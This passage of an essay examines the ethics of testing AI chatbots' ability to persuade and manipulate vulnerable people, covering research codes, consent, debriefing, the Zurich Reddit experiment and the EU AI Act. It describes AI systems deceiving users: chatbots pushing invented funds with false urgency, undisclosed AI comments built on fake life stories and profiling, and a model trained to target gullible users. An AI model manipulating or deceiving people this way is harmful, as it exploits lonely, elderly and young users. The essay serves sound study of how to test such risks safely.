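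The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, the best-known code for medical research, changed in a similar way in its 2024 revision. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki revised to modernize research ethics standards*, people consulted on the revision repeatedly objected that excluding vulnerable people by default had left "enormous gaps in medical knowledge". Researchers must now weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion. They still need a reason to recruit especially vulnerable people, for instance that studying a less vulnerable group couldn't answer the research question.

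A trial of an investment chatbot isn't medical research, so these codes don't strictly apply to it, but their reasoning is still relevant. Unlike a patient in a drug trial, who may get better, a lonely man gains nothing when a chatbot tries to sell him a bad fund. CIOMS is strictest about research that can't benefit its participants. If they also can't consent, the risk to them must normally be minimal.

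### Layers instead of labels

The older codes listed vulnerable groups, such as prisoners, children and the very old. The Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna objects that such labels treat vulnerability as a permanent part of who someone is. In an interview for Just Emergencies' *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), Luna proposes thinking of vulnerability as layers that a person can gain or lose. For example, a woman with an unwanted pregnancy gained a layer of vulnerability in Argentina while the law prevented her from ending the pregnancy, but being a woman is not in itself a vulnerability.

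Luna describes a layer of vulnerability as a disposition, which does no harm until something triggers it. The retired teacher may have had poor judgement about investments for years without losing money, because nobody had offered him an investment until the chatbot's pitch triggered the layer. Some layers also cascade: they create new layers or make existing ones worse. If the teacher loses his savings, he may be too ashamed to see his sister, and then he has nobody to consult about the next offer.

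Researchers should identify the layers, judge how harmful and how likely each one is, and deal with the worst first. Suppose one layer gives the teacher a 30% chance of losing £1,000 and another gives him a 2% chance of losing £100,000. The expected losses are £300 and £2,000, so researchers should address the second layer first. The duties Luna lists are to avoid making a layer worse, to remove or at least reduce it, and to help people protect themselves. Researchers could meet the last duty by teaching participants after a trial to recognise the tactics that worked on them.

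This account fits the evidence on susceptibility better than a list of groups does, since age predicts little once testers know about someone's memory, knowledge and money. But it is harder to administer, because an ethics committee can quickly check whether a study recruits anyone over 75 but can't easily check every layer of every participant. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, which applies Luna's idea to psychiatric inpatients, acknowledges that fixed categories appeal to committees for this reason, but warns that they encourage box-ticking. *Shared decision making in mental health* argues that labelling people with mental illness as vulnerable leads researchers to overprotect and exclude them, so little is known about them and they end up less protected.

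CIOMS tries to combine the two approaches. It avoids treating whole classes of people as vulnerable but lists characteristics committees should look for, such as a limited capacity to consent or dependence on someone with power over them. It also recommends consulting the people concerned. For a chatbot trial, that could mean asking a seniors' club or a group of people living alone to read the plan and point out what would upset them.

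### Consent when the purpose is hidden

Participants will watch for false urgency if researchers tell them that an AI will use it to sell them a fund. But if researchers say only that participants will try a financial assistant, the participants haven't agreed to be manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to the second approach, telling people in the finance studies that they were testing a new investment platform. In the policy studies, the researchers barred participants from leaving the browser window to stop them looking up the invented non-profits.

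CIOMS treats withholding information as less serious than actively misleading people. Researchers who withhold the purpose of a procedure should usually ask participants to agree to learn it only at the end. Researchers who mislead participants must convince an ethics committee that the risk is minimal, that the study has significant social value and that no other method would give valid data. They must also show that they haven't hidden anything that would have led a reasonable person to refuse.

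The last condition is difficult to meet in a manipulation trial, because some reasonable people would refuse to take part. Researchers could describe the whole study to a separate group and ask whether they would have taken part. This group would need to resemble the people the researchers plan to recruit. If 95% of an ordinary panel would agree but only 60% of its loneliest members would, the overall figure would hide how many of the people at greatest risk object.

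A panel company could also ask its members once a year whether they accept invitations to studies that may mislead them. This lets members choose without revealing which study contains the deception. Being asked makes participants somewhat more suspicious in general, but a control group drawn from the same members would be equally suspicious.

The CIOMS rules require researchers, before they analyse the results, to tell participants what was withheld from them and let them withdraw their data. This can bias a trial if the people who were fooled are the most embarrassed, and so the most likely to withdraw. Suppose a chatbot moves 20 of 100 participants, who are lonely, by 15 points and the other 80 by 1 point, for an average of 3.8. If half of the 20 withdraw their data, the average falls to about 2.6, and the trial understates the effect by about a third. Researchers can at least publish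 how many people withdrew from each group, and calculate how large the effect could have been if those people were the most affected.

### What a debriefing can undo

A *debriefing* is the explanation that participants get after a study. In the Google DeepMind studies it consisted of a video, a written text and a compulsory quiz. The quiz is useful because people tend to click through the last page of an online study. But passing it shows only that participants understood the explanation. They may know that the fund was invented and still be more willing to invest in risky funds than they were before the study.

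In 1975, the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores. They then debriefed them, explaining that the scores had been decided in advance and had nothing to do with their answers. People given high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than people given low scores rated theirs. A fuller debriefing, which also explained how first impressions survive after the evidence for them is gone, mostly removed the effect.

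Researchers should measure beliefs again after the debriefing. If the control group puts 40% of its money in a risky fund, the chatbot group puts in 55%, and the chatbot group's figure falls to 45% after the debriefing, a third of the effect remains. Asking again a week later would show whether the rest of the effect returns. This later check matters most for people with failing memory, who may remember the chatbot's pitch but forget the correction.

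Researchers don't need to undo every change in a participant's beliefs. If an AI used accurate facts to persuade someone that a subsidy wastes money, the researchers shouldn't try to talk him out of it. They should correct any false claims, tell him that the AI was assigned a side, and show him the best arguments for the other one.

Debriefing can also hurt participants. CIOMS warns that deception may wrong people even if it doesn't harm them, and that they may resent it. A lonely person who learns that a friendly companion was following a script may conclude that he is easy to fool. It helps to tell participants how many others responded the same way.

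### How much harm a trial may risk

Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they used fictitious charities, funds and food supplements. This meant that nobody could lose a pension or get ill from taking a supplement. A committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, oversaw the work.

Small stakes make a study less realistic, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge, because people may treat a £1 bonus very differently from their savings. Researchers can't solve this by raising the stakes in a trial with vulnerable people, because these participants stand to lose the most and have to be protected.

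Researchers can make the influence harmless instead, as Gressel and colleagues did with their app. A chatbot could try to persuade lonely people to phone an old friend or check the fees on their bank account. This would measure how strongly the chatbot influences them, and might do them some good. The results would be less informative about harmful requests, since people may be more willing to follow advice that is obviously in their interest.

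As another safeguard, the researchers could recruit in stages, starting with people at low risk, moving to moderately lonely people if nothing goes wrong, and ending with the loneliest. Before starting, they should decide what would make them stop, such as a certain rise in distress compared with the control group. A person outside the team should decide whether that point has been reached, because the team will want to finish.

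Participants in long trials with companion chatbots also risk becoming attached to something the researchers will switch off. In the UK AI Security Institute's month-long trial, some people felt worse about their AI after saying goodbye to it. Researchers should give the end date at the start, repeat it during the last week and offer a conversation with a person afterwards. Leaving the chatbot on wouldn't solve the problem, because it would continue the exposure without supervision.

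Attachment also weakens consent. Participants can leave a trial whenever they like, but a man who has come to depend on his nightly chat may stay in a trial that is making him lonelier. CIOMS notes that vulnerability can affect people throughout a study, not only when they sign up. A member of the research team should therefore ask participants again, perhaps every week, whether they want to continue. The chatbot shouldn't ask, because they may be staying to please it.

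### Children and people with cognitive impairment

Under the CIOMS guidelines, a child can take part in research if a parent gives permission and the child agrees, as far as the child can understand the study. Parental permission doesn't normally override a child's refusal. If the research can't benefit the child, researchers should study adults first, unless only children can provide the data. An ethics committee may accept slightly more than minimal risk if the study has compelling social value and couldn't be done with adults.

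The line-judging experiment would probably pass these tests if a chatbot replaced the robots. A study in which a chatbot spends a month trying to become a 13-year-old's best friend would be much harder to justify.

Asking parents for permission also changes who takes part. A teenager who hides his AI companion from his parents won't bring home a permission form for a study of AI companions, though he may be at greater risk than one who tells his parents about it. Anonymous surveys can reach some of these teenagers without exposing them to attempts to influence them, but surveys can't measure how much a chatbot changes their minds.

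Testing adults with dementia raises a similar difficulty, because the decline that may make them susceptible also makes them less able to consent. CIOMS advises judging the ability to consent separately for each decision. Someone who can't manage a pension may still understand that she will talk to a computer for ten minutes and can stop at any time. If she can't understand this, a legal representative decides, taking her past values into account, and she can still refuse. People in the early stages of dementia can also record in advance whether they would want to take part in such research later.

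CIOMS warns that representatives may have interests of their own. A son who worries about his inheritance may want to know whether his mother is easy to persuade, and the result might later be used in court. Researchers should therefore promise not to give individual results to relatives. They may need an exception for participants who turn out to be losing money to a real scam, and they should explain the exception before anyone agrees to take part.

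### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in an experiment. They chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the user's view, the user can award it a symbol called a delta, which researchers can use to measure persuasion.

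The AI posted 1,783 comments over about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The accounts didn't disclose that an AI was writing. Some used invented life stories to support an argument, including those of a rape victim, an abuse counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers checked each comment for harm before posting it, so they evidently judged the comments with invented life stories harmless.

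For some comments, the researchers also had a language model guess the user's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their earlier posts, and the AI then tailored its argument to that profile. These users had posted on Reddit for other reasons, perhaps years before, and couldn't have expected anyone to profile them from their posts in order to change their minds.

Particle News' *University of Zurich halts AI study after Reddit experiment sparks legal action* reports that the AI's comments earned 137 deltas. In their draft, the researchers put the AI's success rate at three to six times that of human commenters. That comparison is weak because humans also post jokes and clarifying questions that aren't meant to persuade, and because nobody followed up with the users to check whether their opinions had really changed. Tailoring the comments was the most intrusive part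 of the experiment, but tailored comments persuaded only about 18% of users, compared with about 17% for generic ones.

The researchers informed the forum's moderators in spring 2025, and the moderators told the users. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the dispute that followed. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. They wrote that disclosure would have made the study impossible and that the users had asked for arguments against their views.

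That last point has some force, since people who post on r/changemyview do want someone to challenge them, but they had asked for arguments from people. A user who gave up an opinion because of a rape victim's testimony had relied on false evidence. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, and rejected the idea that manipulating people without consent carries little risk. Sara Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, was more concerned about the forum itself, which depends on users' trust that they are talking to people.

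The moderators said that they often help researchers who ask beforehand, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method is only a partial substitute, because it can show how persuasive an argument seems to a judge but not whether it changes the mind of the person who asked. A consenting group of Reddit users in a private forum would have been a closer substitute. A reader who commented on Retraction Watch's report drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on secrecy to suggest that the researchers could have asked the forum's members, in general terms, whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The commenter expected them to refuse.

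The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst, interviewed for Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), explains that study participants provide a service, so researchers owe them information about the risks, even low ones. The experiment also fell short of the CIOMS conditions, though these were written for health research. Its social value is arguable, and the need for secrecy has some support. The claim of minimal risk is much harder to defend, because the researchers couldn't know whether the person reading an invented account of rape was a survivor, a 14-year-old or someone in crisis. They had also analysed the results before users learned of the study, so nobody could withdraw their data first.

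The university's ethics committee had seen the plan beforehand. It advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It initially defended publication, arguing that the project had produced important insights at minimal risk.

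Within days, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment", as Ho (2025) reported in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, and the company prepared legal demands. The university announced an investigation and told Engadget that the researchers had decided not to publish (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025). The accounts were suspended, and the ethics committee planned to review such studies more strictly.

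The experiment avoided a weakness of most influence trials, which study only volunteers. It reached ordinary users discussing their own opinions, but it didn't let them choose whether to take part. It also produced very little public knowledge, because the researchers had to abandon the paper. Any team that now asks an online community to help with an honest study of persuasion will have to overcome the distrust this experiment caused.

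### Who else could use the results

A study that shows which people are susceptible to which tactics would help developers protect those people, but it would also help others exploit them. Exploitation needs less accuracy. In an earlier example, recruiting the 2% of a panel who scored highest on a questionnaire produced only about 7 highly susceptible people in every 100, too few for a clear trial. But a swindler who picks people at random would find only 2 in 100, so the same questionnaire would give him more than three times as many highly susceptible people for the same number of conversations.

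Swindlers don't have everyone's questionnaire scores, though, and they have less need to choose their targets carefully as AI makes conversations with strangers cheaper. A map of susceptibility is more worrying in the hands of a company that already has the data. Uğuz (2026) argues in *Are AI Companions Creating A Novel Form of Discrimination?* that businesses built on engagement can profit most from emotionally vulnerable users, because those users form strong attachments and confide a great deal. A company that sells AI companions and learned which users find it hardest to say goodbye could use the finding to support them or to keep them paying.

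Publication can also harm a group that nobody targets. If a newspaper reports that widows over 75 are easy to manipulate, a bank may start to question every widow's payments, even if her judgement is excellent. A draft of the revised CIOMS guidelines allowed researchers to leave some findings unpublished in certain circumstances. The Association of Clinical Research Professionals objected in *Revision of CIOMS 2002 International Ethical Guidelines for Biomedical Research* (2016) that withholding results is the greater risk, as long as researchers limit the potential harm to groups.

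Secrecy would be especially hard to defend here, since developers have a commercial reason to hide that their chatbot misleads lonely people. A sensible compromise is to publish whether groups differed, by how much, and any safeguard that reduced the gap, but not the exact messages that worked best on each group. The researchers could share the messages with the developer, government testers and other scientists who agree not to pass them on. They should commit to this plan before they see the results. Otherwise a company could withhold embarrassing findings by claiming they are too dangerous to publish.

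The individual records need stronger protection than the findings. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives extra protection to special categories of data, including data on health, ethnicity and political opinions. A depression score is health data. Age and loneliness as such aren't in a special category, but a loneliness questionnaire may well count if it reveals something about a person's mental health. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can fall into a special category if they reveal a sensitive trait indirectly, so researchers can't avoid the rules by inferring a trait instead of asking about it.

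The law allows research with such data under safeguards, such as replacing names with codes and collecting no more than the study needs. Codes offer limited protection to people with rare combinations of traits. A published dataset may contain only one 85-year-old retired physician from a given town who nearly fell for a scam, and his neighbours would know who he is. Researchers who share data should therefore group ages into broad bands and keep conversation transcripts under controlled access.

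Even studies of public posts can require care. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* (2025) describes a team that, although it had ethical approval, retracted its paper on Reddit posts after the community it studied became distressed. Only 13.9% of the Reddit studies in one analysis mentioned an ethics review.

### What the AI Act bans

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban covers only systems that significantly distort a person's behaviour, intentionally or not, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. The Act also bans subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques under a similar threshold, whether or not the victim is vulnerable.

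If the investment chatbot takes advantage of the retired teacher's failing memory and he loses half his pension, that could meet both conditions, because the weakness is related to his age and the loss is severe. If it talks the young engineer into an investment that loses £150, the ban probably doesn't apply.

Loneliness isn't on the list. A lonely 40-year-old with a good job isn't old, disabled or in a special economic situation. The Commission's guidelines on the ban give loneliness as an example of something anyone can experience, which this provision therefore doesn't cover. He would have to rely on the separate ban on manipulative techniques. An AI companion that openly encourages him to spend every evening with it, without deceiving him, might break neither rule.

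The law's harm threshold is also higher than what testers can measure. Akbulut and colleagues counted changes well short of significant harm, partly because they couldn't ethically cause anything worse. Their results can show that a chatbot influences people, but someone still has to argue that influence over a £1 bonus is evidence that a chatbot could lead someone to lose a pension. A trial that finds a larger effect on older people would strengthen that argument, which gives a company a reason not to run one. The law only partly counteracts this incentive, by allowing a company to be held liable for an effect it never measured.

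The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that exist solely for scientific research. It also doesn't apply to testing before a product reaches the market, unless that testing takes place in real-world conditions. A trial with consenting participants and invented funds is therefore unlikely to break the ban. But a company that secretly tried out manipulative pitches on its banking customers couldn't defend itself by calling them an experiment. Ethical review and data protection law still apply under both exemptions.

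### Whether simulated users solve the problem

A simulated teacher can't lose his pension or feel betrayed when he is debriefed. A chatbot that threatens or flatters him wrongs no one, so testers can study behaviour that no ethics committee would let them direct at a person. Simulation can also protect real participants. A developer who finds that a chatbot tells simulated users in crisis to cut off their families should fix it before testing it on people.

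Good simulations would rule out some human trials. Researchers who want to deceive participants have to show that no other method would give valid data, and they couldn't show this if simulated users reliably gave the same results as people. They can often show it now because simulated users don't yet reproduce how particular groups of people respond to influence.

Simulated users still raise some of the same concerns. A digital twin made from a lonely woman's interviews or chat history uses her personal data, so she should be able to decide whether a company may practise persuasion on it. Simulated victims are also useful to people who want to manipulate real ones. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to single out gullible users by practising only on simulated ones, and a swindler could train a model the same way without risking a complaint.

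The greatest danger is that a simulation wrongly clears a harmful chatbot. Suppose a chatbot badly misleads 2% of lonely users. A trial with 300 lonely people would mislead about six of them, but they would be supervised, use invented money and be debriefed. If a simulation clears the chatbot and a million lonely people then use it, it would mislead about 20,000. Those people would be risking their own savings, and they would not have consented or be debriefed afterwards.
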